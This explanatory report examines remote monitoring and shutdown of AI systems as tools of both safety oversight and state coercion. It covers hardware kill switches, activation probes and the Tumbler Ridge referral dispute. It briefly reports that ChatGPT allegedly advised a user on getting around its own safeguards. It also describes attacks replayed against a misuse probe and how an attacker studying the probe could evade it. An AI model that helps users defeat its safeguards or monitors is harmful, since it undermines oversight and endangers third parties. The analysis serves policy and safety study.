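# Remote monitoring and shutdown of AI systems as tools of safety oversight and of state coercion

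## What a remote channel is and who can command it

Remote monitoring and shutdown of AI systems means watching, restricting or stopping an AI model, or the chip that runs it, from a distance. AI companies do this daily with the models they host. Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, staff review what it flags, and the company cuts off users who break its rules. Researchers and policymakers have proposed similar controls for the specialised chips that train and run AI models, including location checks, expiring licences and remote off-switches. The stated purpose is safety, but a government could use the same controls to watch people or to put pressure on a company or another country. There is a long-running dispute about whether any design can allow the safety use while preventing the coercive one.

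A remote channel is any means of observing an AI system or chip, or changing what it does, from a distance. The operator is the party that runs the service or holds the keys to the channel, usually a developer, a cloud company or a chipmaker.

### One flagged account

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged an account. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken the company's rules and banned the account, but they did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The user later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister and said that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria.

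Both judgments were based on the same record of the conversations, but OpenAI's rule for acting on it had changed. The company had loosened the rule itself some months earlier, and after meeting Canadian ministers it also agreed, at their request, to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

The record could instead have reached a government through a subpoena or court order. This is compelled access, the use of a channel because a state orders or pressures the operator to use it. Both routes are used in practice. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's own tally of voluntary referrals, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content between January and June 2026.

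### Five questions

The same five questions can describe any remote channel, whether it runs through a chat service or a chip:

1. What can it see?
2. What does it keep?
3. What can it do?
4. Who can command it? (This includes anyone who can compel the operator.)
5. Who can tell that someone used it?

When a developer hosts a model, it can monitor nearly everything users do with it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files against fingerprints of known material). Reviewers who follow up can read the surrounding conversation and look at behaviour over time. In February 2026 OpenAI said how it would now treat an account it had banned eight months earlier, so it had evidently kept enough information to judge the case again. The channel's main power is revocation, the withdrawal of access granted earlier,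 and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) makes accepting this a condition of using the service. Revocation doesn't always keep a person out. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI commands the channel, and governments can too, within the limits of legal process. Users learn of a ban and can appeal it, but OpenAI's description of the process doesn't mention notifying a user whose flagged conversation a reviewer reads and then dismisses.

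Much of this disappears when the customer runs the model in its own environment. The best-documented case is Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model Claude built for US national security agencies, because Anthropic and the Pentagon (now the Department of War) have been fighting over it in court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a monitoring function that scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's prompts, and once a model is in place, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic's prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare exist only in the contract.

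One slow channel survives, because Anthropic trains new models to replace old ones and a customer that wants to keep up has to take them. Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no back door and no kill switch, meaning a function that lets a distant party stop a model or chip from working. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it, which gives them some answer to the fifth question, but how good an answer depends on whether their tests would catch a change that somebody wanted to hide.

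A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, gives up its remote channel altogether. It cannot see how people use the copies, and it cannot recall them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it means finding the user and going to court. Any remaining channel runs through the machine that hosts the model. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, network traffic and power draw for billing (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Classifiers using this kind of data have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their workloads. Cloud providers also have no such records for people who run models on their own hardware.

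That gap is one reason for the interest in chips. For an AI chip in someone else's data centre, most answers to the five questions are still proposals. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track operations and data transfers, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari says a tamper-resistant meter still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development plus four more years for wide deployment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes chips that could report how much computing they had done, where they were and which other chips they were connected to, or that would refuse to work without a licence. Functions like these, built into a chip or its firmware to report on its use or restrict it, are called hardware-enabled mechanisms.

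O'Gara and colleagues also point out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas here the user is the suspected attacker. The design has to withstand an owner with physical access to the chip. This makes the word "backdoor" harder to use precisely. If a backdoor is access that the owner does not know of *or cannot refuse*, then a mandatory mechanism still qualifies even if its documentation is complete and public.

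### Keys, signatures and attestation

Authority over a chip mechanism would usually take the form of a cryptographic key, and so would much of the protection against abuse.

An encryption key is a long number used to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Many systems use keys in pairs, where the owner publishes one, the public key, and guards the other, the private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

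A digital signature uses a private key and its matching public key to show approval. The holder of the private key computes a short code from the message and the key, and anyone with the public key can check that the code fits. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a code that passes. An offline licence uses a signature to control a chip without a live connection. The licensing body signs a message saying that the chip may run until a certain date, and the chip checks the signature against a public key it carries and stops when the date has passed. In one design that Ansari describes, the factory permanently fixes the public key in the chip's memory, so whoever holds the matching private key controls the chip's licences for as long as it runs. A valid signature proves only that someone used the private key, not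 who used it or whether they were threatened.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. Typically the hardware encrypts the memory and stores the key internally. A customer could then send sensitive data to a rented computer without trusting the company that owns it. But the customer first needs to know that the computer is running the promised software inside a genuine trusted execution environment.

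Remote attestation lets a customer check what software a remote machine has loaded. The customer sends a fresh random number. The hardware computes a fingerprint of its loaded software, joins it to the random number (so that nobody can replay an old answer) and signs the result with the chip's own private key. The customer checks the signature with the help of the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expected.

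Attestation only identifies the software; a person has to read it to establish whether it is harmless. The customer also has to trust the manufacturer, and the chip's key has to stay inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who copies a private key could use it to report false information.

### The central argument

The case against remote channels, in its general form, has three premises and a conclusion:

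1. A remote channel carries out any command that comes with the right authority, whatever the purpose behind the command.
2. Some person or organisation holds that authority.
3. A state can coerce the holder, by legal order or by threats to its business or staff.
4. So a state that can coerce the holder can use the channel for anything the channel is able to do.

The first premise more or less describes how signatures and administrator accounts work. The second holds for every setting above except openly released weights, which leave no channel to command. The third needs more care, because "can coerce" covers everything from ordinary legal process to open threats. Ordinary legal process usually works. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 government requests for content that it received in the second half of 2025. Open threats are less reliable. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth,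 the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude or be excluded from defence work, and raised the possibility of compelling the company under the Defense Production Act instead. Anthropic refused. The argument therefore shows what a state has the means to attempt, but not how often it would succeed.

The argument also applies to actors other than states, such as a thief with a stolen key or an operator with plans of its own. The Pentagon had the second concern about Anthropic, and an internal memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The district court found nothing in the record to show how Anthropic could do this.

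The conclusion also understates the problem because it is based on what the channel can do now, which a software update can change. An operator that can push updates can add capabilities to a limited channel, and a state can order the operator to do so. Any limit on a channel is therefore only as firm as the control over its updates, and the five questions apply to the update mechanism too.

### Where a design could break the argument

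Designers can limit what the channel does, so that a coerced operator has little to hand over. The monitor in Claude Gov records risk scores and cannot interfere with the model. A chip that can only prove which country it is in cannot leak its owner's data. But this limits safety oversight, because many safety tasks need a broader channel. For example, no reviewer could have judged the Tumbler Ridge account from a risk score alone.

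They can also divide the authority by requiring a quorum, the number of separate parties that must sign before a command or update takes effect. If three of five signers in different countries must agree, a coercer has to get three of them to sign, possibly under three legal systems. Where *k* of *n* parties must sign, a coercer needs *k* of them to issue a command, while *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block one. A high *k* makes it harder to force a command through, but it also lets a few holdouts block a legitimate emergency shutdown. With expiring licences, a high *k* makes coercion easier, because the harmful act is to *withhold* a signature. If four of five parties must sign each renewal, a state that controls two of them can block it, and every chip will stop working when its licence expires.

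Or they can make every use visible, through notices to the people affected, public logs, or attestation that lets outsiders check which software is running. All three premises still hold under this approach, but coercion becomes harder because a victim who knows about it can sue, complain or leave. However, a state that can require disclosure can often forbid it too, and some coercion is already public, as Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic was by the time it expired.

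### The main positions

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, holds that nobody can limit such access to good uses. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls an embedded kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. It cites the Clipper Chip, a US government attempt in the 1990s to build encryption with official access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia sells chips worldwide and has an obvious interest in opposing such controls, but O'Gara and colleagues note that a chipmaker might want them for itself, to stop customers from using cheap gaming chips for AI training. Nvidia's argument is strongest against controls that are secret or depend on a single key. The company accepts monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. It says much less about a documented mechanism with divided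 authority. Its objection there would have to be that the owner cannot refuse the mechanism.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that engineering can limit the access. They reject unrestricted government access to models and chip activity because it could be abused, and favour narrow measures that reveal only what a rule requires. They acknowledge that much is missing, above all protection against physical tampering by a well-funded state. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms is even less encouraging, because the ones an international treaty would most need are the least mature. For now, limiting access through engineering is mostly a research programme.

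Courts are the usual remedy when a state abuses records held by telephone companies or banks, and the Anthropic litigation shows that they can also protect an AI company, though slowly and incompletely. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. But the court's first order blocking the government's measures came four weeks after they began, when agencies had already cut off access and at least one partner had moved a government contract to a competing model. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the dissenting judge warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept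 the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page listed as ongoing in November 2026. Going to court also depends on knowing what the government did, as Anthropic did, so a user whose conversations went to the police without notice would have nothing to bring before a judge.

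## How AI companies monitor conversations and report users to the police

AI companies use software to do most of their chatbot monitoring. Employees or contractors review the conversations it flags, and the companies report very few of these to the police. OpenAI has had to explain its process in some detail since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so outsiders can learn more about how suspicious conversations are handled on ChatGPT than on other chatbots.

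### How software finds a suspicious conversation

The simplest tools look for exact matches, such as a banned phrase or the fingerprint of a known abuse image. A classifier is more flexible. Engineers train it on labelled examples to score how likely a new text is to break a rule, then choose the score at which it flags the text. A lower threshold catches more real misuse but also flags more innocent people. Staff face the same trade-off when they decide whom to report to the police.

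Context makes monitoring harder because, as OpenAI notes, a message can look harmless alone but worrying beside others from the same user. The company says it has made ChatGPT better at recognizing such warning signs over long conversations. But checking every step of a long conversation with a second language model is slow and expensive, so some developers monitor the first model's internal activity instead.

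An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each word. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds little work and can raise a flag in the middle of a reply. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built to catch people using its model Beam for hacking. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which an AI agent carried out computing tasks. For comparison, they had Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, score the same test passages using a written policy. They set each detector to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Running the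 probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe, since the engineers trained it for this one job and Kimi K3 had only a prompt. Other tests were closer. On single requests outside an agent session, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe also flagged about twice as many harmless ones (5.73% against 2.93%). Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%, while Kimi K3, which read each session whole instead of word by word, flagged one.

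Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. These attacks had succeeded in 8.27% of all attempts, and the probe would have reduced the share that succeeded without being flagged to 0.56%. The attacker was an automated system that got no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that could study the probe would probably do better.

### Review, sanctions and records

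At OpenAI a flag sends the conversation to trained reviewers. They can dismiss it, find that the user broke a rule, or pass it on for a deeper investigation. A reviewer can see that a violent passage belongs to a novel, or that somebody asking about a bombing has just read the news. OpenAI says that it limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. If they find a serious breach, the company closes the account and any others that it can tie to the same person. (Closing accounts is also a way to control customers who threaten nobody, which raises separate problems.)

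On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes their teenager's account over violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI has not defined the warning signs it looks for and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

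OpenAI's description of its process gives no period for keeping flagged conversations. Under its consumer terms in late 2025, Anthropic could keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, but it removed unflagged chats within 30 days of the user deleting them. Google's reviewers, some of them contractors, read some Gemini chats to improve the product and check safety. At that time Google kept the chats they had read for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals. A mistaken flag can therefore cause a company to keep a conversation for longer, and a court can order the company to hand over whatever it still holds.

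### Organised misuse

Companies publish some of what their investigators find. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, counted over 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted since February 2024, including scams, hacking groups and covert propaganda campaigns. In early 2026 the company banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes the large covert influence operation that the user's activity revealed. In August the company banned a cluster of Russian accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts how investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a supposed think tank in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and an index of "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

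Monitoring probably works best against such operations, because they leave patterns across many accounts and a user banned by mistake loses access to a chatbot but doesn't get a visit from the police. The benefit is harder to judge. OpenAI thinks the Russian campaign reached a fairly small audience and acknowledges that such groups often use several AI models, so a ban removes only one of their tools. The company also chooses which cases to publish and cannot count the networks it missed.

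### When a company calls the police

OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. For users who want to hurt themselves, the company instead trains ChatGPT to steer them towards help, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

US law largely leaves companies to decide when to report a threat of violence. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, explains that the Stored Communications Act lets a platform voluntarily disclose user data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard. The law is stricter about child sexual abuse material, which companies must report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the centre in the first half of 2026. It made a little over 200 referrals to law enforcement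 in the third quarter but, as Rijo points out, did not say which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

The outcomes of two referrals are public. In one, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT about a break-up and later described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, reports that officers checked that the woman was safe and learned that he had been harassing her by phone and text for weeks. She had saved many of the messages. The officers arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies in return for eight years' probation and no prison.

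The other case is less clear. Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and ordered to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file also lacked the replies. Replies can show whether a user was role-playing or whether the chatbot encouraged him, and they are the part of the record most likely to embarrass the company.

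### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company scans 10 million conversations, of which 100 contain a real plan to hurt somebody. Its classifier detects 90% of the real plans and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It would then flag 90 real plans and about 10,000 conversations that contain no such plan. These numbers are invented, but false alarms can outnumber real cases in any search for something rare.

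The classifier flags 90 real plans. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 conversations, which is about 10,000. The chance that a flagged conversation contains a real plan is therefore

90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%,

or about 1 in 112. The classifier errs on only one innocent conversation in a thousand, but there are 100,000 innocent conversations for each real plan. For half of all flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000.

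Even showing that a classifier was that good would be hard. In the tests by Alfano and colleagues, a text classifier called GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions. With a sample of that size, its actual false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.12%, which is higher than the rate in the example.

Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers recognise 90% of the real plans and dismiss 99% of the false alarms, the numbers change like this:

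| Stage | Real plans | Innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Referred to the police | 81 | about 100 |

Almost half of the referrals are now correct. Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee, which a large company can easily afford. But the result depends heavily on how careful the reviewers are. If they dismiss 95% of the false alarms instead of 99%, the company reports about 500 innocent people to the police along with the 81 real cases, and only 14% of referrals are correct.

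Reviewers can do nothing about the ten plans that the classifier never flagged. They also see only what the user wrote. The Florida officers could talk to the woman and read her texts, but OpenAI's reviewers could not check whether the user had ever contacted her. The example also assumes that real plans are clearly distinct from idle talk, but some people who write down a detailed plan never act on it, and they may not know themselves whether they will.

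### Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge case, monitoring software flagged the user's conversations in June 2025. OpenAI banned the user but said the conversations didn't meet its threshold for calling the police, which at the time was credible and imminent planning.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old attacker shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. Within two weeks of the attack, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had known of the account and had not told the police.

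Canada's AI minister convened a meeting with OpenAI on 24 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that new AI regulations could follow if the company did not act quickly. OpenAI sent its letter two days after the meeting. Besides the looser referral criteria and the direct police contacts, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would better detect banned users who open new accounts, as the attacker had done, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems.

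The dispute then moved to the courts. In September, Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involved local policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. On 21 September, the province also sued in San Francisco.

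The province's suit alleges instead that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. No court has tested it. If it is true, the reviewers thought the conversations were serious enough to report, and a more flexible written threshold would not by itself stop leaders from overruling them again.

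OpenAI had given the attacker's second account to the police soon after finding it, but it tried to keep the conversations from nearly everyone else. It refused the provincial government's request for them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In November it asked the court to keep the records sealed and to throw out the lawsuits. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). In early December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the conversations with most redactions removed. They may show how obvious the danger was in June 2025 and how ChatGPT responded. Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to get around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI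 loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

### The pressure to report more

People who want companies to report more users can argue that missing a real threat does more harm than reporting someone by mistake. A mistaken report may lead to a frightening visit from the police, whereas eight people died at Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia states in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is hard to prove, because the call would have come eight months before the attack and nobody knows what the police would have done. But in Florida a report did lead officers to a man who was already harassing the woman he talked about killing.

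Medicine also has a precedent in the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, in which California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding what to do. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers know them only through text.

Liability is pushing companies the same way. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 in an investigation of user safety. British Columbia's suit is mainly about OpenAI's failure to notify the police, but Weichel reports that the province also alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot continued to validate users in crisis and produce prohibited content. A better-behaved model would be the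 most direct remedy for those faults, but a company that wants to show a court it took danger seriously also has a reason to watch its users more closely.

The harms of wider reporting fall largely on people who never planned to hurt anyone, and most of them could not sue. Some would face the police over a story or an outburst, and others would stop talking to chatbots. According to the article on 虎嗅网, users who fear monitoring may censor themselves, which would hide some of the people who most need help. The size of this effect is hard to measure because people who stay away leave no record.

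A company may face dozens of lawsuits for reporting too little but usually faces no consequences for reporting too much. After an attack, any threshold that the attacker's conversations fell below looks too high, and few people ask how many similar accounts belonged to users who never attacked anyone. Suppose that the company in the example above makes its classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 95 real plans instead of 90 but its false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Reviewers then have to read 90,000 more innocent conversations to find five more plans.

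Governments can add to this pressure without passing a law. Canada's ministers got their direct police contacts through a meeting and a warning. British Columbia also wants a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Both governments were responding to the murder of children, and a police contact is a modest request. But little in the system is specific to murder, and another government could ask OpenAI to look for people organising a banned protest. The classifiers, reviewers and police contacts would need new instructions more than new technology. OpenAI's policy sets the limit to physical danger, and the company has already rewritten that policy once.

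OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to giving referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether the new threshold is better than the old one.

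## How governments obtain what AI companies collect

A company that chooses not to report a user may still have to hand over the user's conversations, because a government can demand them. Demands come in four kinds, which differ in how many people they reach and in what a government has to show first:

- **Orders for a known user's records.** Investigators name an account and ask for what the company holds on it.
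- **Reverse orders.** Investigators know what somebody typed and ask the company who typed it.
- **Preservation orders.** A court or agency makes the company keep data that it would have deleted.
- **Orders to build access.** A government makes the company change its product, or leave it unchanged, so that the company can produce data on request.

Most of the public record comes from the United States, where the largest AI companies have their headquarters.

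### Records of a known user

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with early email and data-processing services in mind. Under the Act, investigators can obtain a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, which usually requires no judge and little more than relevance to an investigation. More detailed account records require a court order based on specific facts. The Act lets investigators obtain the contents of some communications without a warrant, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution's Fourth Amendment requires one for email, and large technology companies have insisted on one since. To get a warrant, investigators must convince a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and must describe exactly what they want.

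Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a prompt is a "communication" even though nobody is at the other end. For over 20 years courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, and they have counted search queries as contents. On this reading a chatbot's replies are contents too, so a warrant can produce the replies, which were missing from OpenAI's voluntary referrals in Florida and Brazil. Federal investigators seem to agree, because they cited the Act in a 2025 application for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the paragraph citing it from a template.

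The FBI has used a warrant of this kind against a user of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a man accused of using Grok to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew, and of harassing and threatening her husband. The FBI already knew who he was, so it could request only his prompts. xAI might not have insisted on a warrant. OpenAI's policy requires one for content, but xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

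Investigators can also take the conversations directly from the user's devices. They did so in the fraud case against Bradley Heppner, a financial executive who had asked Claude about defence strategies after learning he was under investigation. Heppner argued that attorney–client privilege protected the chats. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York disagreed, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. A jury convicted him in May, as Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*.

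On the same day as that ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan decided that a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer could withhold her ChatGPT conversations about the case, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Ruling Sparks Legal Warning*. American law separately protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, and courts have yet to agree on when chatbot conversations qualify. But neither ruling gives ordinary chatbot conversations the protection that conversations with a doctor or lawyer have.

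The police often don't need a warrant for the device. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree when officers ask to look through their phones. A student in Missouri let officers look through his after somebody damaged 17 cars in a campus car park. They found that he had asked ChatGPT that night, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty.

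### Finding the person behind a prompt

The first publicly known US federal warrant for ChatGPT data asked OpenAI which account certain prompts had come from. Homeland Security Investigations was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites for child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The agent included two of these exchanges in the warrant application. OpenAI provided a spreadsheet of data, and the government arrested a suspect. Forbes, which revealed the warrant in October 2025, reported that investigators had not needed OpenAI's data to identify him because he had disclosed enough about himself in the undercover chats.

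Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly narrow. The replies were long and distinctive enough to make a match with the wrong account very unlikely, and the agent had good evidence against whoever had received them. A warrant for everyone who searched for a particular street address is much broader. It might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier. Pfefferkorn expects investigators to seek similarly broad warrants for chatbot prompts, and calls these reverse prompt warrants. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned, which should exclude such warrants. However, a company that can search its records for one prompt can probably also list everyone who typed it.

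Such requests can grow quickly, as they did for location data. With a geofence warrant, police draw a boundary around a crime scene and ask a company which phones were inside it. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At one point they made up over a quarter of the US warrants it received. In July 2025 Google moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

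In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that police conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they used a geofence warrant to obtain phone location data from Google. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had asked Google for the location of every phone within 150 metres of it during a one-hour period. Google first supplied the locations without names. Officers narrowed the list in two steps, and Google then identified three people, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. The majority replied that people don't truly share information with a company merely by using the ordinary services on their phones, and compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs stored on a company's servers.

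A chatbot conversation resembles an email or a private document at least as closely as a location history does, so courts will probably treat a demand for prompts as a search too. But a search can be lawful, and the Supreme Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) points out that this leaves the legality of reverse warrants open. The trial judge had found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith, which means a user can win the constitutional argument and still go to prison because of what the search found.

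### Keeping what users delete

An investigator who fears that data will disappear can ask the company to preserve it. Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider must keep an account's data for 90 days if a government agency requests it, and the agency can renew the request for another 90 days. A judge doesn't have to approve the request. The company hands nothing over until the agency obtains a subpoena, order or warrant, but the user can no longer destroy the record by deleting it. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts and two demands for content covering eight accounts.

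The largest known preservation order came out of a private lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they worried that the company was deleting conversations that could help their case. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The legal test in a civil case is much looser than probable cause: a party must keep evidence that may be relevant, within limits of proportionality, even if nobody suspects the people whose conversations it keeps. The order covered chats that users had deleted and chats in the "temporary" mode, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days, but not those of ChatGPT Enterprise customers. OpenAI appealed to the district judge and lost. Its duty to save new chats ended that September, but it had to keep much of what it had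 already saved.

The publishers also wanted to read conversations. Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, reports that the court ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to give them 20 million, and that within three months they were asking for 108 million more. OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing conversations over. Removing these details protects people less in a chat than in a table of figures, because users often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their own words.

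No government asked for the archive of deleted chats, but investigators with a warrant could have tried to search it. *The Surveillance State*, a commentary by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, argues that making a company preserve everybody's chats is itself a seizure. The firm wants courts that issue such orders to require separate storage, a log of everyone who opens the archive, and automatic deletion when the lawsuit ends. These precautions are fairly cheap and would also help protect the archive from hackers, who would find it an attractive target.

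### Orders to build or keep a means of access

The demands described so far work only if the company can read its own data. If it cannot, a government may order it to change the product. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a technical capability notice can require a company to remove encryption that it has applied itself. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and must weigh its likely benefits, cost, technical feasibility and the number of users affected. A judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, then reviews the decision. Reading a message still requires a separate warrant. The company must not reveal that it has received a notice, and the government can serve notices on companies abroad.

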